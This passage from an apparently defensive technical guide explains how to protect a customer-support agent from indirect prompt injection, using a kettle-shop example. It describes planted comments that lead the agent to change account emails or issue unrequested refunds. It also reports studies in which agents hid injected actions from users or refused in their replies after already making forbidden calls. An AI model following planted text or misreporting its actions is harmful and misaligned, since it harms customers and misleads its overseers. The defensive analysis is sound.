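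The training could also make an agent worse at handling legitimate requests. Ruth's refund request reaches the model through `read_ticket`, so it is part of a tool result and has the lowest rank. A model that ignored every request in a tool result would never refund anyone. The agent's model has to learn to act on Ruth's request when the shop's rules allow it, without treating her ticket as a source of new rules.

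### Marking untrusted text

Software can also mark untrusted text before the model reads it. It might put a label at each end of a ticket or insert a special symbol between the words. The developer's instructions then tell the model to treat marked text as data, not as commands. Researchers call this spotlighting. It requires no retraining, so a company can use it with a model it rents.

Supabase found that warnings around query results reduced the risk but did not remove it. LivePI gives rougher evidence of how much labels help. Its attacks always worked when a stranger's chat message reached the model in the user's role, but at most 20% of the time when the text was in an email. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the chat attacks were direct requests and the emails used various disguises. Ye and colleagues found that models can give more weight to a text's style than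 to its marker, which is a reason not to rely on labels alone.

Marking the input has modest drawbacks. Labels make it longer, and symbols between words could make it harder for the model to copy an order number or address correctly. A company can check for this by comparing task completion on legitimate tickets with and without the marks.

For the marks to help, the kettle shop's index also has to record the source of each passage. If the software marks the whole returns page as untrusted, the agent may disregard the real refund policy, and if it marks nothing, the stranger's comment looks official.

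### Filters that screen what the agent reads

A classifier filter is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software withholds the text from the agent. Other detectors inspect the API calls the agent proposes.

Dingeto and Leeney, who work for StackOne Technologies, trained a small filter called AgentRedGuard on attacks from their own benchmark. They then tested it on 133 pieces of planted text from four products that they had left out of the training:

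| Filter | Attacks detected | Honest tool results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard | 99.2% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's injection filter | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| WildGuard | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 0% |

The other four filters did badly at least partly because their developers had not trained them on text from business software. A company that relies on a general-purpose filter to screen support tickets may therefore have almost no protection.

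AgentRedGuard had an advantage because the same two Claude models wrote the attacks for both its training and this test. It detected 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had contributed to its training. When Dingeto and Leeney left a type of attack out of the training, the filter still caught 82% to 89% of that type. They explain that it learns surface features that many attacks share, such as fake audit notes and certain kinds of domain name.

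The filter also greatly reduced successful attacks. Dingeto and Leeney took attacks that had worked at least once on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash and ran them again with the filter on. The success rate fell from 86–88% to about 11% on all three models. They reused the same planted text, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform against text written to get past it.

The filter's effect on legitimate work is less clear. It flagged none of 110 legitimate tool results, but a sample that small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, a support desk whose agent reads 1,000 legitimate tool results a day would lose 27 of them. Dingeto and Leeney do not report task-completion rates with the filter running. The filter adds a small delay, typically 39 milliseconds per tool result on an ordinary processor.

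Dingeto and Leeney also tried showing the filter the user's request. This seemed to work perfectly at first, but the filter had learned to recognise which requests came from the attack cases, and it flagged 80% of harmless results paired with one of those requests. When they corrected the training data, the filter ignored the request altogether. A larger model might be able to compare the result with the request, but it would be slower and more expensive than the small one they used.

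Zhao and colleagues used a simpler filter that looks for known patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Together with fixed rules for tool calls, it stopped every LivePI attack on GPT-5.3-Codex. They had designed the defence for those attacks and tested both parts together, so the result doesn't show what the filter contributed.

### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

A low attack success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt has no effect on another. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

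1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the kettle shop would need an attack success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

If the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test were independent, then by the same formula Opus 5's rate of 2.0% would mean about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 74%.

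Real attempts are often not independent. If a planted text always works on half of all agents and never on the others, repeating it leaves the success rate at 50%. Dingeto and Leeney found a milder version of this on Haiku 4.5. A single attempt worked in 55% of cases, which would give 91% after three independent attempts, but repeating the same text three times worked in only 69%.

The results of the screen-control test of Opus 4.6 were even further from the formula's predictions. With a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt, the formula predicts 79% after eight. VentureBeat reported a rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Some attacks were evidently much harder than others, so the average rate for a first attempt didn't predict later ones well. But an attacker who revises the text after learning from failures can do better than the formula predicts,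 whether the defence is training, marking or a filter.

An attacker can get many attempts from a single comment posted on a shop's returns page. The agent may read the comment with every refund request, so 100 customers asking for refunds would give the attacker 100 chances, each on a different account. Limiting how many messages one person can send does not prevent this, because the attacker posts only once.

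## Checks between the model and the API

Training and filters make a model less likely to propose a harmful call, but some harmful proposals will still get through. A policy check handles these with ordinary code outside the model, which applies fixed rules to allow or refuse each call the model proposes. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker can't get a forbidden call allowed by repeating it.

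Complete mediation is the security requirement that every use of authority pass through a check. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a similar aim for agents, that untrusted text an agent has read should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models can reliably meet this aim, so they propose agents that can do less. This approach suits support agents because a company can list the few jobs they have to do.

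The rules for checking API calls must come from a source that injected text can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the agent could add accounts to the approved list, injected text that corrupted a call could also corrupt the list.

### Narrow credentials and the customer's session

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The kettle shop's service account can read every customer's records and use every tool at any time, which is far more than one refund needs. The shop could start by splitting the account, giving the code that looks up orders a read-only credential and the code that pays refunds a credential that can only pay refunds.

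Even then, each credential would cover every customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* criticises roles on the same grounds, because a "support assistant" role includes permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. The large cloud providers' permission systems can limit which kinds of tool an agent may use, but they don't record which customer's request justifies a particular call.

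A narrower credential would cover one action on one object and expire soon afterwards. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy checker whose permissions work this way. Each permission names a person, a resource, an operation, a destination, a maximum amount and a period of validity, and a call must match it exactly. Quick expiry makes stolen credentials less useful, such as the keys that leaked into a ticket comment in TrendAI's demonstration, but it does little against an injected call made during Ruth's own session, while the credential still works.

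The shop also has to stop the model from choosing whose records to open. At present, the model passes an email address to `look_up_orders`, and any customer's address will do. With session binding, Ruth logs in, the server stores her customer number in the session, and the software adds that number to each call. The model has no argument in which to name anyone else. The same approach works for all five tools:

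| Tool | What the model supplies | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Nothing | The number of the open ticket |
| `look_up_orders` | Nothing | The logged-in customer's number |
| `issue_refund` | Order number, amount | The customer's number and the card used for the order |
| `send_email` | Subject, body | The address on the customer's account |
| `change_account_email` | Nothing | A link to the account settings page |

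Session binding prevents most of the thefts the shop has to worry about, because an agent that has read only Ruth's records can't put other customers' details in an email. The check in the last row is stricter. The agent no longer changes the address, so Ruth has to change it herself on a page that requires her password.

A ticket that arrives by email has no session. The agent can still answer general questions, and the shop can send the customer a login link before the agent opens any records. An employee's session gives access to every customer, so when an agent works for employees, the software should limit the agent's access to the customer on the open ticket.

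Companies also have to choose where to put the check. *Authorization Architectures* compares six places and finds a trade-off. Code close to the model has access to the conversation and the task, but another program may be able to bypass it and call the API directly. A check inside the payment system is much harder to bypass, but may receive only a valid credential and an order number. The kettle shop can combine the advantages of both if its software sends Ruth's verified customer number with each call, so that the payment system can check again who owns the order.

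### A policy check for refunds

The shop's refund policy is still a paragraph in the model's instructions. As code, it could look like this:

```
function check_refund(call, session):
    if session has no verified customer, or has expired:
        refuse
    if call has any argument besides order_id and amount:
        refuse
    order = order_database.find(call.order_id)
    if order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
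        refuse
    if today > order.delivered_on + 30 days:
        refuse
    if not (0 < call.amount <= order.paid - order.refunded):
        refuse
    if call.amount > 100:
        send to an employee
    otherwise:
        allow, and pay order.original_card

    if any line above causes an error:
        refuse
```

The function takes the caller's identity from the session and everything about the order from the shop's database. The model supplies only an order number and an amount. It can't supply a destination, because the function refuses any extra argument and always pays the card used for the order. The function also refuses the call if the order is missing or the database connection fails, since an attacker might otherwise look for ways to cause errors.

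Suppose Ruth logs in and asks for a refund for a cracked lid. In a second conversation, she makes the same request, but a stranger's comment on the returns page leads the agent to propose refunding another customer's order before hers.

| Check | Ruth's refund | Injected refund |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | Order 48213, £34 | Order 47950, £89 |
| Caller | Customer 3120, logged in | Customer 3120, logged in |
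| Order owner | Customer 3120 | Customer 2864, so refuse |
| Delivery date | Six days ago | Not reached |
| Amount | £34 paid, nothing refunded yet | Not reached |
| Limit | Below £100 | Not reached |
| Destination | Card used for order 48213 | Not reached |
| Result | The shop pays £34 | The shop pays nothing |

The wording of the comment makes no difference to the result, because the function never reads it.

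The function can fail when calls arrive close together. If the agent sends Ruth's refund twice before the payment system answers, the function may check both calls against a record that shows no refund. Sankar and colleagues deal with this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unclear, the reservation stays in place and the software does not retry the call automatically.

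### A refund that passes every rule

The function would still allow the refund in the descaling case, where Ruth asks only for advice and a planted comment leads the agent to refund her kettle. She is logged in, the order is hers, the kettle arrived six days ago, and £34 is within the limit.

Tracing the source of each argument might not help, since the order number and price both came from the shop's own database. The title of *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls such values "trusted-but-unauthorized arguments". The check lacks evidence of what Ruth requested, and the shop can get it by asking her:

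```
    proposal = (session.customer_id, "refund", order.id, call.amount)
    if no unused confirmation matches proposal:
        show the proposal to the customer and wait
```

These lines go just before the function allows the refund. The shop shows Ruth the exact refund on a page it controls, and its server records her click. The agent can't create that record. If Ruth wanted only descaling advice, she can decline, and the shop learns that something has gone wrong.

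Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a product exchange in a shop, where a note in a tool result leads the agent to try to send the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account. A claim in the note that the customer has already agreed doesn't count as a confirmation. A real confirmation covers only one action with particular arguments, works once, and becomes invalid if the relevant records change.

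A confirmation button is safer than asking a model to decide whether "yes, go ahead" in a chat refers to a particular refund. The mathematical proofs behind LeanGuard don't cover the step from conversation to recorded consent. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a second model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

Confirmation won't stop Ruth from lying about the lid, and a thief who has taken over her account can confirm as easily as she can. It also adds a step for every honest customer. That seems a minor inconvenience for a refund, but asking before every order lookup would annoy people for little benefit.

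### Permitting a tool and authorising a call

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes giving an agent a tool, which he calls capability gating, from authorising a particular use of it. If `issue_refund` is on the agent's list of tools, capability gating allows the agent to call it, and a type check then confirms that the amount is a number, but neither establishes that this refund should go ahead. He audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit and found that all three provide the list but leave the decision about each call to the agent's developer.

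The lack of a check between the model and the API matters more for cheaper models. In a laboratory comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The tests ran in a sealed environment, and no call reached a real service.

He also built a policy check, ScopeGate, which refuses any call to a tool that has no rule, any call with a restricted argument whose value is not on an approved list, and any payment above a ceiling. It also requires a unique key for certain calls to prevent accidental repeats. In a simulated payment agent, each of three models proposed paying an attacker's account in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate refused every time. It also refused 48 malformed or disguised calls, and 29 unauthorised calls from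 an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These results are not very surprising, because a program that compares an account number with a list should refuse a number that isn't on it. The tests were more useful for finding programming errors. An early version of ScopeGate approved an amount of "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. The code refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but checking whether this value is greater or less than another always gives false. The kettle shop's function avoids the error by requiring the amount to be inside the permitted range.

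ScopeGate has no rule about whether the customer requested the action, so it could allow the descaling refund. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) addresses this gap with a system called SARA, which is based on the observation that text can lead an agent to propose an action without authorising that action. For example, a user may ask an agent to find a report and send it to Alice. The agent needs the file's name from a search result, but an instruction in that result to send a copy to someone else adds a recipient the user never chose.

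SARA first turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects. If text from a tool later urges an action, SARA begins to review calls that change something, and allows one only if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and its target fall within the user's request.
2. Any records it depends on came from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
3. Every argument has support from the request, from those earlier calls, or from a safe default.

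If a value first appeared in a planted instruction, later appearances don't count as support for it. Otherwise, an attacker's address could become acceptable after the agent looked it up once.

The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer laboratory benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds along the way. With GPT-4o-mini, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. When the researchers stopped SARA from refusing calls because of their arguments, the rates rose to 2.5% and 2.7%. This is good evidence for Mellafe Zuvic's distinction, because the extra attacks that succeeded had passed the checks on the goal and the sequence of calls, and were wrong only in a detail such as the recipient.

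Unlike the kettle shop's policy check, SARA uses language models to interpret the request and judge whether a call fits, so it can make mistakes. It also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. SARA assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so a support desk would have to give it only what the verified customer wrote in the current conversation.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

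A company can also design the agent so that planted text has less influence over what it proposes. The action selector is the simplest of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A model matches the customer's message to one of a fixed set of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. The model never receives the results of those actions, so text planted in a help page or order record can't steer it. The service is less flexible, though, and a request that nobody anticipated will fail.

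A less restrictive option is a fixed plan, in which the agent decides on the sequence of tools before it reads any untrusted text, and the software refuses to run anything else. For a refund, the kettle shop's sequence would be `read_ticket`, `look_up_orders`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. A comment on the returns page could no longer add a call to `change_account_email`. It could still alter the contents of the planned calls, such as the refund amount or the body of the email, so the shop would also need its policy check.

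Support tickets create a problem for this design. A personal assistant gets its request from a trusted user and can plan before opening anyone else's documents, but the kettle shop's agent doesn't know what Ruth wants until it reads her ticket. One solution is to write a plan in advance for each category of ticket, such as refund, delivery question or product advice, and have a model without tools sort each ticket into a category. Text in a ticket could then cause the wrong plan to be chosen from a short list, but couldn't add a new one.

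In Willison's dual-model design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives the untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. If the privileged model needs the order number from a ticket, it calls the quarantined model to extract it, and ordinary software stores the result in a variable. The privileged model can pass that variable to a tool without receiving its contents.

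Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planning model writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and how to pass data between them. Willison notes that the restricted language lets software mark untrusted data and follow it through the whole program. A simplified program for the kettle shop might be:

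```
order_number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
order = look_up_order(order_number)
issue_refund(order.id, order.paid)
```

Here the software tracks provenance by recording that `order_number` came from the ticket and `order.paid` from the shop's database. The shop can add one rule that a refund amount must come from the database, and another that an order number may come from a ticket only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer. If the quarantined model followed a planted instruction and returned somebody else's order number, the second rule would block the refund.

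CaMeL needs its policy rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with the rules switched off, in which one category of injection succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Separation alone also failed in some tests where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. A support desk would make the same mistake by telling its agent to do whatever each ticket requested.

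*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a way to add provenance checks without having the agent write a program. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and works out which tools the task needs and where their arguments should come from. Software then compares the agent's actions with the planner's output.

#### The customer-service chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to a furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. To keep one customer from returning another's furniture, they recommend either asking the customer to log in when the chatbot tries to act or limiting the chatbot to that customer's data throughout the session.

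They consider planted text in the shop's help articles a low risk because they assume that employees wrote the articles and that the search index contains no product reviews. They worry more about what customers type, including text that an attacker has tricked a customer into pasting. Such text could make the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it in a link or image address that sends it elsewhere.

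The paper compares three designs for a furniture retailer's support agent. A classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture is easy to add, but an attacker can get past it by including a furniture question alongside an unrelated request. An action selector that allows only requests on an approved list is stricter, but will sometimes turn away an honest customer. The third design removes the customer's message from the model's input once the software has turned it into a database query. The model then writes its reply from the cleaned query and its result, so instructions in the original message can't affect the reply.

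These recommendations suit a logged-in chat with well-controlled articles. The kettle shop has neither, because its index includes strangers' comments and its tickets come from a public form. It would have to remove the comments from the index and ask customers to log in before it could rely on the same reasoning.

### Protection and lost usefulness

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares several of these defences under the same conditions. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and inexpensive model. "Tasks" means the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. The tool filter, a simple defence related to the fixed plan, limits the agent to the tools a task appears to need.

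| Defence | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 33.3% | 79.0% | 30.9% |
| Spotlighting | 86.2% | 26.2% | 75.2% | 23.0% |
| Tool filter | 39.5% | 1.6% | 24.4% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 71.7% | 0.3% | 49.4% | 0.2% |
| SARA | 81.2% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.6% |

CaMeL gave the strongest protection but reduced task completion. With Gemini, task completion fell by 16 percentage points on AgentDojo and 30 on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, it fell by 32 and 40. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The smaller losses with Gemini are consistent with that prediction, but two models are too few to show a trend.

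On AgentDojo with Gemini, the undefended agent completed only 57% of its legitimate tasks under attack, while the agent with CaMeL completed 78%. A defence that lowers task completion in normal use can therefore raise it under attack. On AgentDyn, however, the agent with CaMeL still did slightly worse under attack than the undefended one.

In a later test with newly generated attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. PromptArmor might be the better choice for a support desk that handles small refunds, if a policy check stood behind it, but it would be a poor choice as the only protection for a tool that could empty a database.

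Much of the lost usefulness comes from unnecessarily strict rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, using the same enforcement software (FORGE) and the same model (GPT-4o). The stricter set refused any consequential call once untrusted text had entered the agent's input. The other set checked whether the user had requested the individual call's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

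Both policies cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%. The agent completed 84% of legitimate tasks with neither policy, 63% with the looser one and 33% with the stricter one. The stricter policy would be almost useless for a support agent, because every refund begins with a customer's untrusted message.

Rules written for a particular business can interfere much less with legitimate tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also turned the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into code, and tested them without attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini's score on the airline tasks fell slightly. When FORGE refused a call that broke the policy, it returned a reason, so the agent could correct its mistake. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

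Sankar and colleagues got a less encouraging result for the same kind of shop. Across five smaller Qwen models, average completion of retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with LeanGuard, even when its refusals included reasons. LeanGuard's retail rules include one stricter than the shop's written policy, and smaller models may be worse at recovering from a refusal. A company that runs a cheap model should therefore test how well it recovers from refusals.

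In their separate security test, LeanGuard cut the success rate of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The lower attack rate is misleading on its own because the researchers gave the agents no write permissions in this test. Attacks that needed a write failed, but so did ordinary bookings and payments. Completion did not fall in the telecom tasks, which rarely needed writes.

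A check on tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's reply. In customer-service and travel cases that the researchers judged on the reply alone, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with LeanGuard and 41% without it. The kettle shop could reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can read and removing links and outside images from its replies.

### Approval by a person

Fixed rules can't settle every case. The shop's function sends refund requests above £100 to an employee for approval, and the shop needs to decide what else employees should review. They add little when code can already tell that an order belongs to somebody else. They are more useful for judging a photograph of a cracked lid, or a request from a customer who has lost access to the mailbox on her account. Approval also makes sense for actions that reach many people or that the shop can't undo, such as an email to someone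 who is not on the ticket.

A customer's confirmation shows that the customer wants a refund, while an employee's approval is a decision that the shop should pay it. When both points are in doubt, neither check can replace the other, and a large refund may need both.

Approval depends on what the employee can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an employee who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

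They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about simulated requests. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
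| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, which is far too many for approval to be the only safeguard on a dangerous tool.

For a refund, a useful review screen would show Ruth's request next to the proposed order, amount and card, and show that the agent had read a stranger's comment before proposing the refund. *Authorization Architectures* recommends letting the reviewer narrow or edit an action as well as approve or refuse it. The screen should take these facts from the software's records, since an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe its action misleadingly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn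 that even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden inside an outgoing message.

The software then has to carry out exactly what the employee approved. The approval should lapse if the agent later changes the amount or recipient, or if the order record changes. Hossain and colleagues make this one of their design principles, and LeanGuard's single-use confirmations apply the same rule to customers.

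Fatigue is harder to fix. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half the requests were harmful. An employee at a real support desk might approve hundreds of legitimate refunds before seeing an injected one, and would probably be less alert by then. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

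The best remedy is to ask employees for approval less often. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screen can also block actions automatically. In a separate test with one agent, automatic blocking cut harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor detected 89% of the violations in the test, so some harmful requests would still reach an employee or go through. At the kettle shop, the policy check can refuse clear violations and customers can confirm routine refunds, which leaves employees more time for the few cases that need their judgement.

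## How unauthorised calls can be detected

Some unauthorised calls will get past the kettle shop's policy check, because nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. The shop then has to notice them from its records, and ordinary logs are little help. Its payment system might write this line for Ruth's refund:

`10:42:07 POST /refunds account=support-agent order=48213 amount=34.00 status=200`

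If a planted comment had caused the refund, the log line would look the same, with the usual credential, the usual address for refunds and status 200 (success). Security software commonly looks for failed logins, unfamiliar programs and connections to strange servers, and an injected refund involves none of these. The agent may also make thousands of similar requests a day, so a few extra refunds wouldn't stand out. Discovery can be slow. Meta took 44 days to discover the incident that involved 20,225 accounts.

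### Why the agent's reply is poor evidence

The shop could read the agent's replies instead, since an agent that has changed an account might mention it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often agents do. They ran 949 combinations of a legitimate task and a planted instruction on AgentDojo, and had GPT-4o judge whether each final reply revealed the injected action. These are the results for an attack they had designed to stay hidden, with no defence running:

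| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden | Share of successes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

Older attacks varied more in how often the agent's final reply left out the injected action. One stayed hidden in only 8% of its successes on Llama, and another in 83% of its successes on Gemini. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the final reply's tendency to describe what the agent did last. They examined 2,087 successful runs of the older attacks. In 68% of the hidden cases, the agent had returned to the user's task before replying. In 71% of the cases where the reply mentioned the injected action, the agent had stopped after carrying it out.

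Ruth's ticket fits the hidden pattern. If the agent changes her login address and then pays her £34 refund, its email to her will probably mention only the refund. The email is accurate, and Ruth has no reason to complain until she can't log in.

An agent's reply can refuse a request that the agent has carried out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) analysed 17,420 laboratory runs on six models in *Mind the GAP*. In most runs, the request for forbidden data came directly from the user rather than from planted text, and it was often worded to get around the model's safety training. In some runs, the model was instructed to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. In 219 of these, it still made a forbidden call while refusing in its reply, about 5% of the attempts made under that instruction.

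The rate was much higher when the instructions encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 refused in 266 of those runs, and in 211 of these refusals (79%) it had already attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, after all the calls, so some models may have made a call, recognised the problem and then refused. If so, the figures make their behaviour look worse than it was, but a reviewer who read only the refusal would still miss the call.

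In *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to summarise a web page containing planted text. It sent private data to the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those runs its reply looked harmless. The conditions favoured the attacker because Lan and colleagues used one small model, qwen2.5:7b, and put the secret directly in its input. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a current support agent would leak data. The harmless replies matter more, because they show that an agent can complete its legitimate task well while leaking data.

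A reviewer should therefore compare the reply with the calls and their effects. *Lumen-bench* (2026) describes how to do this afterwards by rerunning stored tool calls on a test system and checking what changes. This method needs no further output from the model, and it can distinguish a call that looks dangerous but does nothing, such as a search on a field that doesn't exist, from one that deletes a file.

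### What to record for each call

A useful record covers what led to the call as well as the call itself. This one describes the injected address change at the original kettle shop, before it added any checks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 7715 |
| Requester | Ruth Adeyemi, who typed ruth@example.com into a web form and did not log in |
| Text read before the call | Ticket 7715, the returns page, a visitor's comment on that page, order 48213 |
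| Tool | `change_account_email` |
| Arguments | Customer 3120, returns@example.net |
| Provenance of each argument | 3120 came from the order system, and the address came from the visitor's comment |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because the shop had no rule for this tool |
| Result | The account system changed the address |

An investigator could find the cause from the provenance entry alone. Without it, the record would show a customer number, a plausible address and a successful change.

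*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, also recommends recording what the agent saves to memory and the messages agents send one another. Both matter when text from one ticket affects a later one. The sample record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that allowed the call and a hash of the information behind the decision. The hash, a short fingerprint of that information, would let an investigator confirm that nobody had altered the stored text since.

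Provenance is the hardest field to fill in. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes software that adds a "source" field to every tool and instructs the model to complete it. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but the attacker may have misled the model that completes the field.

Searching the stored text is more dependable. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators can reconstruct an agent's actions, describes an audit that checks whether a value appears in the user's genuine request and then finds earlier outside records containing it. For returns@example.net, the search would find the comment. The search would be less useful for an amount such as 34.00, which might appear in a dozen places, or for an address that the model had assembled from separate parts. Finding a value in a text also doesn't prove that the text caused the call.

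The agent's service account shouldn't be able to edit the log, or an injected call could delete the evidence. The log will contain customers' messages and addresses, so the shop has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries.

### Signals and what they miss

With these records, the shop can look for calls that deserve attention.

**A call to a tool that doesn't fit the task** is suspicious, such as an address change on a refund ticket. To detect these calls, the shop can list the tools that each kind of ticket normally needs. *Agent-Sentry* similarly compares an agent's calls with those in known legitimate runs. This check misses harmful calls to expected tools, such as a refund for the wrong order, and will also flag honest customers with unusual problems.

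Software can detect access to another customer's record by comparing the customer number in each record the agent opens with that of the person who wrote. This would have revealed an agent collecting addresses from old tickets. It misses the attack on Ruth, since the stranger's comment affects only Ruth's account. It is also a weak signal for an agent that works for employees, who open many customers' records every day.

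**A call may be unauthorised if its destination first appeared in untrusted text.** For example, the address returns@example.net was not in the shop's records before the stranger's comment. *ARGUS* (2026) applies this idea to every argument in a proposed call. It divides what the agent has read into harmless and anomalous passages, then checks which of them support each value. But a customer who has changed email provider will also put a new address in a ticket, so this signal needs a second check, such as a message to the old address. The signal also misses attacks that use an already trusted destination. In the Supabase demonstration, the stolen tokens went into the attacker's own support ticket, where the agent was supposed to write.

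**Unusual volume.** If an agent that normally looks up 40 customers in an hour looks up 400, something has probably gone wrong. Slow attacks stay below any limit on volume. Lan and colleagues also tested splitting a secret into four pieces and sending each in a separate request. Sensitive data was recognisable in the first request in 97% of ordinary runs but only 26% of split runs. Splitting also made the attack fail more often, because the model had more steps to get right.

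The shop should count API calls across tickets as well as within them. If one planted comment changed 100 accounts, no single conversation would contain an unusual number of calls, but grouping the calls by destination would show 100 accounts changed to the same address.

One agent recruiting another can be a sign of an unauthorised call. In Costello's ServiceNow test, an agent that categorised tickets recruited one that could rewrite them. A log linking both agents' calls to the administrator's original request would show that a categorising job had ended in copying a restricted ticket. Recruitment alone is weak evidence where agents routinely hand work to each other, and the signal is useless at the kettle shop, whose single agent already has every tool.

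### Decoy records

A decoy record is one that no legitimate task should touch. The shop could invent a customer with an address and a few orders, and set up an alert for whenever the agent opens that record. Security teams call such decoys honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists his four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

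Decoys work best against attacks that access many records. An agent following instructions to collect every customer's details would collect the invented customer's too. TrendAI encrypted a whole customer table, which would also have changed any decoy in it, but the alert would have come after the damage. Backups and sales reports also read every record, so the shop should alert only on access by the agent's own account. If the shop has limited lookups to the logged-in customer's records, a decoy alert would also show that this limit had failed.

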